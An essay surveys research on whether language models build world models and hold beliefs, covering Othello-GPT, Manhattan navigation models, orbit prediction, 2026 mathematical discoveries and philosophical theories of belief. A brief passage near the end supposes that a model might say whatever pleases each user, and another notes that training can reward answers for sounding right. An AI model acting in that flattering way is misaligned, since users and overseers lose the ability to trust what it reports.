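In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller imagine two English speakers stranded on separate islands, who send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is good at statistics and learns to predict how one castaway replies to the other. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in that castaway's place. Small talk goes well. Then the other castaway writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are, so it can't work out any useful advice.

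Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between the form of an utterance and what the speaker intends to communicate, which usually involves something outside language. Millière and Buckner connect this argument to the older grounding problem, in which someone with only a dictionary would go from symbols to more symbols without reaching the things they stand for.

One group of replies relies on how names work. Someone can refer to a historical figure while knowing almost nothing true about that person, because the name has come down through a chain of speakers. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model's words could inherit reference from human text in the same way, although critics doubt that a model can intend to use a name as others do. Even if the reply succeeds in defending the meaning of the model's words, it doesn't show that the model knows anything about Dallas, because it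 would also apply to a system that knew only the city's name.

Piantadosi and Hill instead argue that meaning comes largely from how concepts relate to each other. "Perpetual motion machine" is meaningful although no such machine exists, and text contains plenty of information about how it relates to "energy" and "impossible". Opponents question whether statistical correlations between words amount to the inferential relations this theory requires.

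Others think experiments can test whether the octopus would fail, since predicting the messages well might require encoding something about sticks and bears. Asking a chatbot about bears is a poor test because its training text contains a lot of advice about them. Researchers have therefore built small artificial worlds, where they know exactly what the training text left out.

Such experiments can support three conclusions. The weakest is that a language model's activations represent some structure in the situation the text describes. A stronger one is that the model uses this representation to produce its output. The strongest is that its representations form one coherent world model, which stays consistent however the language model arrived at a situation and can also be used for tasks the language model wasn't trained for.

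### Reading a game board from a list of moves

Othello is a two-player game played on a board of 64 squares. A player must place each disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs all over the board, and these colours change with every move.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal Othello moves. Each game was only a list of squares, such as A4 or H6. The model received no rules, no picture of the board and no disc colours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. Memory alone can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers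 removed from the training data every game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible, a quarter of all possible games.

They then trained probes to tell from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, these probes got about 1.7% of squares wrong, compared with about 26% with an untrained model's activations. But this worked only with probes that were small neural networks. Linear probes, which take a weighted sum of the activations, got more than 20% of squares wrong.

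Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the earlier linear probes had been trained on the wrong categories. Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players in turn, so sorting discs into "mine" and "yours" lets it apply the same rule on every turn. Linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" classified 99.6% of squares correctly at the best layer, compared with 75% for black, white and empty.

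### Why editing the board is better evidence

An accurate probe doesn't show that the model uses a representation of the board to choose its moves. The sequence of moves determines the board, so a powerful probe might itself work out part of the board from activations that record only the moves. The model might also compute the board without this affecting its output.

Li and colleagues therefore changed the activations until the probe classified the disc on one square as the other colour, then let the model finish its prediction. Suppose it is Black's turn and a row contains a black disc, a white disc and an empty square, in that order. Black can play on the empty square because this traps the white disc. If the researchers change the white disc to black in the model's representation, the move no longer captures anything in that row. A model that uses this representation should stop predicting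 the move, unless the move captures discs in another direction.

The model's predictions did change to fit the edited board. For each edit, the researchers compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the new board, counting as errors both the illegal moves it included and the legal moves it missed. The average was 0.12 errors per board, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had stayed the same. On boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06, compared with 2.59. The second result is especially informative because the model couldn't have seen a game that led to such a board.

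Nanda and colleagues got similar results with a much simpler edit. Adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the model's activations left 0.10 errors per board. Adding the direction for "empty" made the model treat a disc as though nobody had played it, and left 0.02 errors per board.

However, the internal board only partly explains Othello-GPT's moves. From about halfway through a game, the model often identified the legal moves in a layer before the complete board became readable. When few squares are left, simpler rules may be enough to identify them. Millière and Buckner cite later work that describes the model as a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined results give a reliable prediction. They also point out that nothing suggests the model tries out future moves on its internal board.

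Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the training with seven larger or newer models, including Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. When trained on all the synthetic games, every model predicted illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time. When the models had to predict two moves in a row, the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2%. The researchers also mapped the models' internal representations closely onto each other, which suggests that the models had learned similar features of the board. They consider this a counterexample to Bender and Koller's view. But earlier training on ordinary text helped the models little with Othello and often slowed their learning. The results therefore show what a language model's architecture can learn from moves, but they don't show what existing chatbots have learned from text.

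### Dallas, Texas, Austin

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2023), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark looked for representations of location and time in Llama 2 models, which are trained on ordinary text. They gave the models place names and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the activations. They did the same with dates, using historical figures, works of art and news headlines. The probes could predict approximate locations and dates for examples they had not been trained on.

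A model could learn such a map entirely from patterns in text, since writers tend to mention neighbouring cities together. It would still be a map, because those patterns partly reflect where the cities are. But even if a probe can accurately read the coordinates from the model, the model may not use them when someone asks for directions.

Better evidence that a model uses its internal representations comes from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". Their tracing suggested that features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to produce the answer. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the model named other state capitals, and when they suppressed the features for naming a capital, it gave answers that weren't capitals.

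The researchers then gave Haiku the same sentence with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and recorded which features represented California. They returned to the Dallas sentence, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". The sentence still named Dallas, so a memorised link from "Dallas" to "Austin" wouldn't produce this answer. Haiku had found the capital of whichever state its activations represented.

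Lindsey and colleagues found that, even in their clearest example, Haiku used a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route through Texas. The experiment shows that Haiku uses an intermediate fact about geography, but a few such facts don't amount to a coherent map of the United States.

### Good directions from an incoherent map

A model can almost always make legal moves in a game without keeping track of anything. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe a game in which players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full.

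They therefore designed stricter tests and tried them on models trained to give directions in Manhattan. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 one-way links. Each training example gave an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, such as "north" or "southeast". Some models learned from the shortest routes between real taxi pick-up and drop-off points, and others from random routes.

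The models did very well by the usual measures. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-route model were the shortest possible. Almost every predicted turn was legal, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90% of the time.

The researchers then took two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. Both routes have the same legal continuations, so a model with a coherent map should accept the same ones for each. On this test, where a perfect score is 1, the shortest-route model scored 0.10 and the random-route model 0.50.

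Vafa and colleagues also drew the map implied by the random-route model's directions. It had streets with impossible orientations and streets passing over other streets. To check whether occasional mistakes could explain this, they added random errors to correct directions at the model's error rate. The map drawn from those directions was much closer to the real one.

Finally, they added detours by sometimes replacing the model's next turn with a random legal one. The table shows how often the full route was still valid.

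| Chance of a detour at each turn | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest routes | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| Trained on random routes | 99% | 99% | 100% | 97% | 74% |

The shortest routes in the training data averaged about 38 turns. At that length, a 1% chance of a detour at each turn means about 32% of routes have at least one. The success rate fell by 30 percentage points, so a single detour was probably enough to ruin most of the routes that had one. The random-route model did much better, presumably because its training data already included many different routes to many different places.

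### A faithful map that the model loses its place on

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, looked inside the random-route model and came to a different conclusion about its map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could identify the intersection from the model's activations with at least 90% accuracy. To test whether the model used this information, they changed the activations when the taxi was one move from its destination. The new activations represented a different intersection, from which the destination was also one move away but in another direction. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection. It never chose that move without the edit, and chose it in only 8% of cases when the researchers inserted a random intersection instead.

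The model also represented which streets connect the intersections. When Beckmann and colleagues activated the pattern for one intersection and gave the model a direction, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of streets. A separate set of activations indicated the direction of the destination. Without these activations, the model still made legal turns but often failed to reach distant destinations.

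According to Beckmann and colleagues, the errors occurred because the model sometimes lost track of its position on the map. Thousands of intersections share a small part of the activations, so their patterns overlap. On long routes far from the destination, which were rare in training, the pattern for the true position weakens and the pattern for another intersection can become stronger. The model may then choose a turn that would be legal at that other intersection.

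This explanation also casts doubt on what the two-route test measures. In all 146 pairs the researchers inspected, including 94 that failed the test, the model's activations indicated the correct shared intersection for both routes. When the researchers continually strengthened the pattern for the true position, the model's score on this test rose from 0.52 to 0.69, and its success rate with detours rose from 63% to 72%. These improvements support the explanation, but many failures remained, so losing its place may not be the model's only problem.

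The reply's defence doesn't extend to the shortest-route model. Beckmann and colleagues could identify only 12.7% of its intersections with the same accuracy, and it never passed their detour test. The two models therefore differ in how well they represent the city, even though both give valid directions 99% of the time on ordinary routes. Architecture also matters. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) reports that models with more layers did substantially better on the taxi task.

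### Predicting orbits without the law of gravity

A street map is a list of places and connections, but many people would expect a model of the physical world to include laws. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 109 million weights on ten million simulated solar systems. Given the coordinates of the sun and planets at regular intervals, the model learned to predict the next ones almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect).

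The researchers then asked whether the model could easily learn about the force that keeps a planet in orbit. According to Newton, this force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun and r is the distance between them. They trained the model further on some examples of the force, had it predict others, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions.

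They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance. As a check, they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, and the same search found the correct law all five times.

A planet's mass barely affects its path around a much heavier sun, so the model couldn't have inferred the mass from the coordinates. The researchers allowed for this by including two force values from every test orbit in the further training, since only the distance varies within an orbit. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a meaningless formula.

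In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) attribute much of the failure to how the model received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals, each with its own token, so at the start of training the tokens for neighbouring positions were no more related than those for distant ones. Liu and colleagues found that the finished model had learned only a rough map of space, in which a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. The map's coordinates matched the true ones with an R² of 0.86.

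They then trained models on continuous coordinates, adding some noise to make long predictions more stable. Models given a long stretch of the orbit learned to fit an ellipse, as Johannes Kepler had done before Newton. Those given only the last few positions developed representations of force. The architecture can therefore learn something like Newton's law from orbits, but the researchers had to hide most of the orbit to rule out the easier solution of fitting an ellipse.

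Kepler could predict where planets would be without knowing about gravity, and his ellipses describe the solar system, not just a series of numbers. A model that fits ellipses could therefore represent real structure and still be useless for calculating forces. Vafa and colleagues showed that excellent predictions don't guarantee knowledge that transfers to a related task.

They found a milder version of this in Othello. Models trained on moves tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both, as if they had kept only the information needed to predict the next move. Yet training on moves did help with new questions about the board. After further training, a transformer first trained on moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one without that earlier training.

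### Do large models apply what they represent?

The taxi and orbit models each learned from a single kind of data, so their failures may be weak evidence about chatbots. Vafa and colleagues also tested large language models in both papers, on a smaller scale. The 2024 test used puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the whole arrangement. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers for each set about which further clues were possible, and it scored only 0.21 out of 1 for consistency.

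In 2025, researchers gave OpenAI's o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the coordinates of a planet at 450 moments and the size of the force on it at ten of them. The prompt explained that the planet was orbiting the sun but called the forces only "outcomes". The models predicted most of the remaining forces poorly, and the formulas that best fitted their predictions were not Newton's law of gravitation, although that law must have appeared many times in their training text. The test covered only five solar systems, and a physicist might need a while to guess what the numbers were. It shows that a model may fail to apply a law it can state, which is different from not having the law at all.

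Beckmann and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lepori, Linzen and others, which found that language models can build a representation from information in the prompt and then fail to use it when a task requires it. In the *HalluWorld* tests, newer models rarely misread a simulated world but still often mispredicted what would happen in it. Overall, there is good evidence that large models represent and use some facts about the world. But nobody has shown that these facts form a single coherent model of the world, and the seating puzzles and *HalluWorld* are evidence that in some settings they don't.

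### Why a world model is not yet a belief

Nanda and colleagues describe their edits as changing Othello-GPT's "belief state", and the phrase has some merit because beliefs can be mistaken and, apparently, so can the states in these models. Millière and Buckner suggest testing for this by finding an error, checking whether the activations misrepresent the situation in a way that would explain it, and then correcting them to see whether the error goes away. The taxi model comes close to passing this test. In one group of its errors, the activations represented the wrong intersection, and removing that pattern reduced the probability of an illegal turn by 55%.

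But representing a situation is different from believing it is real. A chess player can picture a position three moves ahead without believing that the pieces are already there. As far as anyone knows, Othello-GPT has no separate way to represent a board as merely possible, because whatever board it represents determines its next prediction.

Models trained on ordinary text have the opposite problem, because they have to predict novels, lies and thought experiments as well as encyclopedias. To continue a flat-earther's argument, a model may need a detailed representation of a flat earth, including what is at the edge, and it may use this representation consistently for pages. That would count as a world model by the standards of the Othello experiments, even though the same network describes the flat earth as imaginary when asked in a different conversation.

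Researchers looking for a belief would therefore need to show that the model treats some of what it represents as true, which truth probes are meant to detect, and that it still does so when the wording changes. According to Millière and Buckner, Goldstein and Levinstein accept that language models have robust internal representations but doubt that these amount to beliefs, partly because the models' answers vary so much between prompts.

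## Can a system trained to imitate produce what nobody has written?

People already knew about the boards, streets and state capitals that models represent. A harder test of the imitation claim is whether a model can get something right when its training text has no answer, or mostly has the wrong one. In 2026, language models passed this test on two famous problems in mathematics. The difference between learning to imitate text and learning to be right helps explain how.

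### One problem, two kinds of training

A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? The right answer is 5 cents. Many people answer 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20.

In an invented example, 40% of the solutions in a training text give 5 cents and 60% give 10 cents. A model chooses between the two answers and assigns the right one a probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), where θ is a number that training adjusts.

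Suppose 40% of the training text answers a question correctly and 60% gives the same wrong answer. Let p be the probability that a model gives the right answer, and let θ be the log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Training by imitation raises the average log-probability of the text, 0.4 ln p + 0.6 ln(1 − p). The slope of this expression with respect to θ is 0.4 − p, so training pushes p toward 0.4. A model that already gave the right answer 90% of the time would become less accurate.

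In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answer and a program checks it, giving a reward of 1 for the answer "5 cents" and 0 for anything else. The average reward is p, and its slope is p(1 − p), which is positive for every p between 0 and 1. At p = 0.4, where imitation stops, the slope is 0.24, so training continues to push p towards 1.

The model might also reach 5 cents by an argument that nobody has written down. Reinforcement learning would give that argument the full reward, even though imitation gives it no credit. But reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already produces occasionally, and most of that starting ability comes from imitation. If a model solved a problem once in a million attempts and made 1,000 attempts during training, it would have about a 0.1% chance of earning any reward. A program that checks only the final answer will also reward a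 bad argument that happens to end in 5 cents.

*Pause or Fabricate* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with training on example answers, using the same data for both. The data were mathematics problems with a missing premise, which the model had to notice before it could solve them. A small Qwen model succeeded 73.5% of the time after reinforcement learning and 62.7% after training on example answers. The paper attributes the difference to the feedback a model gets on its own choices during reinforcement learning, which examples can't provide.

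### The unit distance problem

In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart on a line give n − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2n, because most points have four neighbours one unit away and each pair involves two points.

A grid gives more pairs with a different distance. Since 3² + 4² = 5², a point well inside the grid has 12 others at a distance of 5: four along its row and column, and eight that are three steps away in one direction and four in the other. Shrinking the grid by a factor of five gives about 6n pairs one unit apart. By choosing better distances as the grid grew, Erdős got n^(1 + C/ln ln n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/ln ln n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could give essentially more pairs.

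OpenAI (2026) announced in May that one of its internal models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, the model's construction gives at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014.

Erdős's grid consists of the numbers a + bi, where a and b are integers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced this number system with more complicated ones, which form regular lattices in many dimensions. Each lattice has many steps whose length is exactly 1 in each of the planes that make up the larger space. Two points separated by such a step are therefore one unit apart when the lattice is projected onto one of those planes. The model used theorems from algebraic number theory, some from the 1960s, to show that suitable number systems exist.

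Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, with their comments, in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. The problem came from a collection of Erdős problems that OpenAI was using as a test, and the model worked on it without help.

Several of the comments bear on whether the model could have been copying. Most experts believed the conjecture, so a model copying its training text would have been more likely to try to prove it. Arul Shankar observed that the model spent most of its reasoning looking for a counterexample. Sawin explained that people would have abandoned the most natural generalisation of the grid because, for any fixed number system, it gives the same bound as Erdős's. Improving the bound requires a sequence of increasingly complicated systems. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly tried to construct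 a counterexample, and had thought of using such a sequence but found it daunting.

But most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Timothy Gowers suggested measuring a proof's difficulty by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. For this proof, the hints might begin with looking for a counterexample, generalising the best known construction and trying number systems of increasing complexity. He guessed that the set would be fairly short, and shorter than the one for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated proof about a related problem. Melanie Matchett Wood thought that a group of suitable experts would have found the counterexample if asked to look for one. She also pointed out that we can't tell from one success how often models claim to have proofs that turn out to be wrong.

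The model did recombine known ideas, as human mathematicians often do. But that is very different from stitching together likely sequences of words, because a proof fails if one necessary step is false, and the most likely thing to write about this conjecture was that it was true. It is unclear how much reinforcement learning contributed, since OpenAI described the system only as a general-purpose reasoning model.

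### The Jacobian conjecture

A polynomial map turns one list of numbers into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. Its Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches volume around each point. Where the determinant isn't zero, nearby inputs have different outputs. The Jacobian conjecture stated that if a polynomial map from n complex numbers to n complex numbers has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, it can be reversed, so even inputs far apart never share an output.

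In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in a casual social media post, as Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’* recounts. He had found it using the language model Claude Fable 5, after another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, prompted the question. With u = 1 + xy, the map is

F(x, y, z) = (u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy), y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy), 2x − 3x²y − x³z).

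The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone can check this with school algebra. At the second point, for example, u is −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4. *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also verifies the map with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs.

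Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why on his blog, What's new, in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). The map has degree seven, so its determinant can have terms up to degree 18. The determinant is constant only if 1,329 coefficients are zero, but a general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients to adjust. Tao concluded that a brute-force search was highly unlikely to find such a map.

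Mathematicians have since found a geometric explanation. In other coordinates, the map multiplies a linear polynomial by a quadratic one. A cubic with three different linear factors, L₁L₂L₃, can be written as L₁ times L₂L₃, L₂ times L₁L₃, or L₃ times L₁L₂, so three inputs give the same output. Because the explanation came later, it doesn't show how Fable arrived at the map. The counterexample covers three or more dimensions, and Tao noted that the two-dimensional case was still open.

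### The pull of likely answers

Training by imitation does affect a model's performance, even on tasks that have nothing to do with predicting text. In *Embers of Autoregression* (2023), Thomas McCoy and colleagues predicted that language models would do better when the right answer was likely text. They tested this with rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places in the alphabet, so that STAY becomes FGNL. The same rule decodes every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of likely sentences correctly and only 13% of unlikely ones.

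Writing out the steps didn't remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy, 2024) compared GPT-4's final answers with the letters it had decoded one at a time. The letters were right more often than the answers, especially when the message was unlikely. For example, a model might correctly decode S, T, A and Z and then answer STAY.

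Replacing an unlikely word with a more common one can be reasonable. Suppose that a decoder misreads 5% of letters, that each wrong letter is equally likely, and that STAY is 1,000 times as common in messages as STAZ. If the decoder reads STAZ, the odds are 1,000 × (0.05/25) to 0.95, or about two to one, that the message was really STAY. Correcting it is sensible in ordinary use but causes errors on a test with deliberately odd answers. A person who was unsure of the decoding might make the same correction, so the effect is evidence of a strong expectation about text and doesn't by itself rule out beliefs.

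In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning. It did much better than earlier models, but its accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. It also generally used more reasoning when the answer was unlikely.

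The earlier models had also done much worse on rare versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letters of words instead of the first. That gap nearly disappeared with o1, which scored 99.9% on second letters and 100% on first letters, though it needed far more reasoning for the second letters. The gap returned when the researchers made some tasks harder, as when o1 had to sort words that all began with "i" and did better in alphabetical order than in reverse. McCoy and colleagues concluded that training for reasoning reduces the influence of next-word prediction without necessarily removing it.

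More recent work shows signs of the same influence. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) found that better instructions helped models most with the less common cipher shifts. In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026), Cheng, Griffiths and Snell gave small models random letters and asked which shift had produced them. No shift was more plausible than another, but each model consistently favoured some. Neither experiment repeats the comparison between likely and unlikely answers, and o1 is now two years old, so the effect could be much smaller in the models that solved the problems of 2026.

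### Passing on knowledge and discovering it

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, argue that large models are more like writing, print and markets than like intelligent agents. People observe the world, revise their ideas and form new beliefs, and these technologies let others use the results. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is in effect drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. On this view, models hallucinate because they have "no conception of truth and falsity", and they should be most accurate in situations common in their training data. The cipher results fit that expectation well.

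The unit distance proof also fits Farrell and colleagues' suggestion that models could reveal connections across human knowledge that no individual had seen. But they imagined people exploring with models as maps, whereas OpenAI's model found the connection between geometry and number theory and completed the proof before any person had seen either. This was a discovery in the ordinary sense, and it counts against the idea that models only pass on what people have found. It is weaker evidence against the claim that models aren't agents, because people chose the problem, developed the theorems the model used and judged the result.

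The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati offers a similar interpretation of reasoning models in Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). He thinks they perform "approximate retrieval", something between pattern matching and reasoning, and that the text they write before answering mainly makes a good answer more likely. His laboratory found that replacing a model's correct reasoning text with incorrect or irrelevant text didn't reduce its performance on a formal task. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI replied that the model behind the unit distance proof reasons as a person would. He also said that OpenAI had released the model's chain of thought, but the company had released a rewritten summary of it.

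If retrieval can return an argument that nobody has written, we may not be able to tell its results from those of reasoning. The disagreement is then about what happens inside the model, and showing that the model can solve another problem won't settle it.

### Questions without an answer key

Both discoveries were in mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong and experts or programs can check it. This also makes mathematics well suited to reinforcement learning. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. These are first results, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the tests as models improve.

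Such a gap matters for the imitation claim because no program can check the answers to most of what people ask a chatbot, such as whether a policy is fair or a research idea is worth pursuing. Training on these questions has to rely on human examples and on ratings, which may reward an answer for sounding right. A model could therefore go well beyond its training text in algebra and still mostly repeat it in politics.

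A model can make a mathematical discovery and not believe it afterwards. The blog post *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) describes a conversation with Claude a couple of days after the Jacobian counterexample appeared. The blogger asked what most mathematicians had believed before the discovery, and Claude answered that there was no counterexample and that the conjecture was still open. The reply may have come from a different version of Claude, but Fable 5 would have had the same difficulty, because finding a counterexample in one conversation doesn't change the weights used in the next. A mathematician who had found it would have gone on believing that the conjecture was false. The discoveries of 2026 show that language models can do more than copy, but they don't establish that a model has stable beliefs, even about its own discoveries.

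## What would count as a belief in a language model?

Whether Claude ever believed that the Jacobian conjecture was false depends on what a belief is, and philosophers disagree about that even in the case of people. A simpler example illustrates the disagreement. A user asks an AI assistant for the capital of Australia, and it answers "Canberra". A week later, the user gives it access to a travel site and asks for a flight to a conference "in the Australian capital". The assistant books a flight to Canberra, although flights to Sydney are cheaper.

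One quick argument that the assistant has beliefs is that it seems to know that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and anyone who knows something also believes it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) sets out this argument, using Paris as the example, but objects that having a belief takes an internal state of believing, and that carrying information isn't enough. An atlas also carries the information that Canberra is the capital, and nobody thinks atlases have beliefs. Theories of belief differ over what the assistant would need that an atlas lacks.

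### Beliefs as the best explanation of behaviour

According to interpretationism, the view of the philosophers Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system has beliefs if beliefs and desires best explain what it does. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) explain in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that a system's desires are the goals its actions promote, and its beliefs are what would have to be true for its actions to promote those goals. On this view, a system doesn't need any particular kind of internal state to have beliefs.

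The booking makes sense if the assistant wants to do what the user asked and believes that Canberra is the capital. If it had the same desire but believed that Sydney was the capital, it would have bought the cheaper ticket.

Beliefs and desires explain actions only together, so many combinations of them can explain a single action. Suppose an assistant is booking a ticket to Australia's capital. A ticket to the wrong city wastes $400, and looking up the capital costs $4 in time and computing. Booking without checking has an expected loss of (1 − p) × $400, where p is the assistant's degree of belief that Canberra is the capital. This loss is below $4 only when p is above 0.99. If the assistant cares about the user's money as much as the user does, it must therefore be at least 99% sure to book without checking. If it cares a tenth as much, the loss counts as $40 and the threshold drops to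 0.90. We would need to observe many choices with different stakes to tell whether the assistant is confident or careless.

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, use interpretationism to argue against the idea that models only transmit human text, as a photocopier does. Their evidence is that models can introduce a new name for a new thing. No earlier writer can have decided what such a name refers to. Beliefs and intentions also explain the behaviour more easily than the details of the network do. They argue, without trying to prove interpretationism, that anyone who gives it some credence should become more confident that models have beliefs.

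DeVita, in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?*, makes the usual objection to interpretationism, which is that it attributes too many mental states to AI systems. It implies that even a chess program has beliefs, because we can predict the program's moves by supposing that it wants to win and believes its queen is in danger. Dennett accepted that consequence. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, replies that a chess program's "beliefs" are confined to the game, whereas a language model's belief-like states cover almost every subject people write about, combine to give new conclusions and, in an agent with tools, guide real actions. These states differ from the chess program's in degree, although the difference is very large.

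Goldstein and Levinstein consider whether models act enough for interpretationism to apply to them. They see no reason to deny that producing text is acting, since we wouldn't deny beliefs to a person who could only type. They cite experiments with the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other, the responder, accepts or rejects the offer. An early version of ChatGPT tended to offer more if it had already played the responder. Coding agents are better evidence, because they divide a task into steps, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and wants to achieve.

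But they also see complications. Users set an agent's goals, many agents begin each session with no memory of the last, and their behaviour reflects pretraining, post-training, the developer's instructions and the user's, with no clear order among them. The point about goals seems the weakest, since a human travel agent also gets her goals from clients and we don't doubt that she has beliefs about capitals.

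Goldstein and Levinstein take instability to be potentially the most serious threat to the view that models have beliefs. If a slightly different wording would have led the assistant to send the user to Sydney, no single belief explains what it does. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might involve a separate agent with its own beliefs and desires. Or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say different things to different people while believing the same thing. But if the second reply is right, what a model says is poor evidence of what it believes, because it says whatever pleases the user. Goldstein and Levinstein leave open whether models have beliefs.

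### An internal state that does a belief's work

Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, hold that a system believes Canberra is the capital of Australia only if it has an internal state that represents this and plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Two assistants could therefore book the same flight even though only one of them has the belief.

Researchers could test whether the same state produces both the assistant's answer and its booking by finding the activations that represent Canberra as the capital and changing them to represent Sydney. If it does, both should change. If the answer changes but the assistant still books a flight to Canberra, separate mechanisms produced the two, and neither looks much like a belief.

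Goldstein and Levinstein think that language models meet the main conditions philosophers have proposed for representing something, because the models' internal states carry information about the world, affect the output and support something like ordinary reasoning. They cite the Othello experiments as part of the evidence for all three conditions.

Another condition is that the representations relate to one another in the same way as the things they represent, as the marks on a map do. Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Patel and Pavlick in which GPT-3, which had only processed text, was given a few examples that matched shades of red to numerical colour codes. It could then match shades of blue to their codes, so it must already have had some representation of how the colours relate.

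The last condition is that a selection process favoured the states because they track the world, as evolution favoured the cells in a toad's visual system that respond to flies. Mollo and Millière claim that post-training meets this condition. Goldstein and Levinstein claim that pretraining does too, when tracking the world helps to predict text.

A model could meet all these conditions, and so represent the world, without believing anything about it. According to *Are language models rational?*, beliefs are distinguished by their standard of correctness. Someone who believes that Sydney is the capital of Australia has made a mistake, but someone who only imagines it has not. *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* says that to count as a belief, an internal state would have to be generally true, fit with the system's other beliefs, occur across different subjects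 and tasks, and help to produce the output. A state that was active when the model answered geography quizzes but not when it booked travel would fail the last two requirements.

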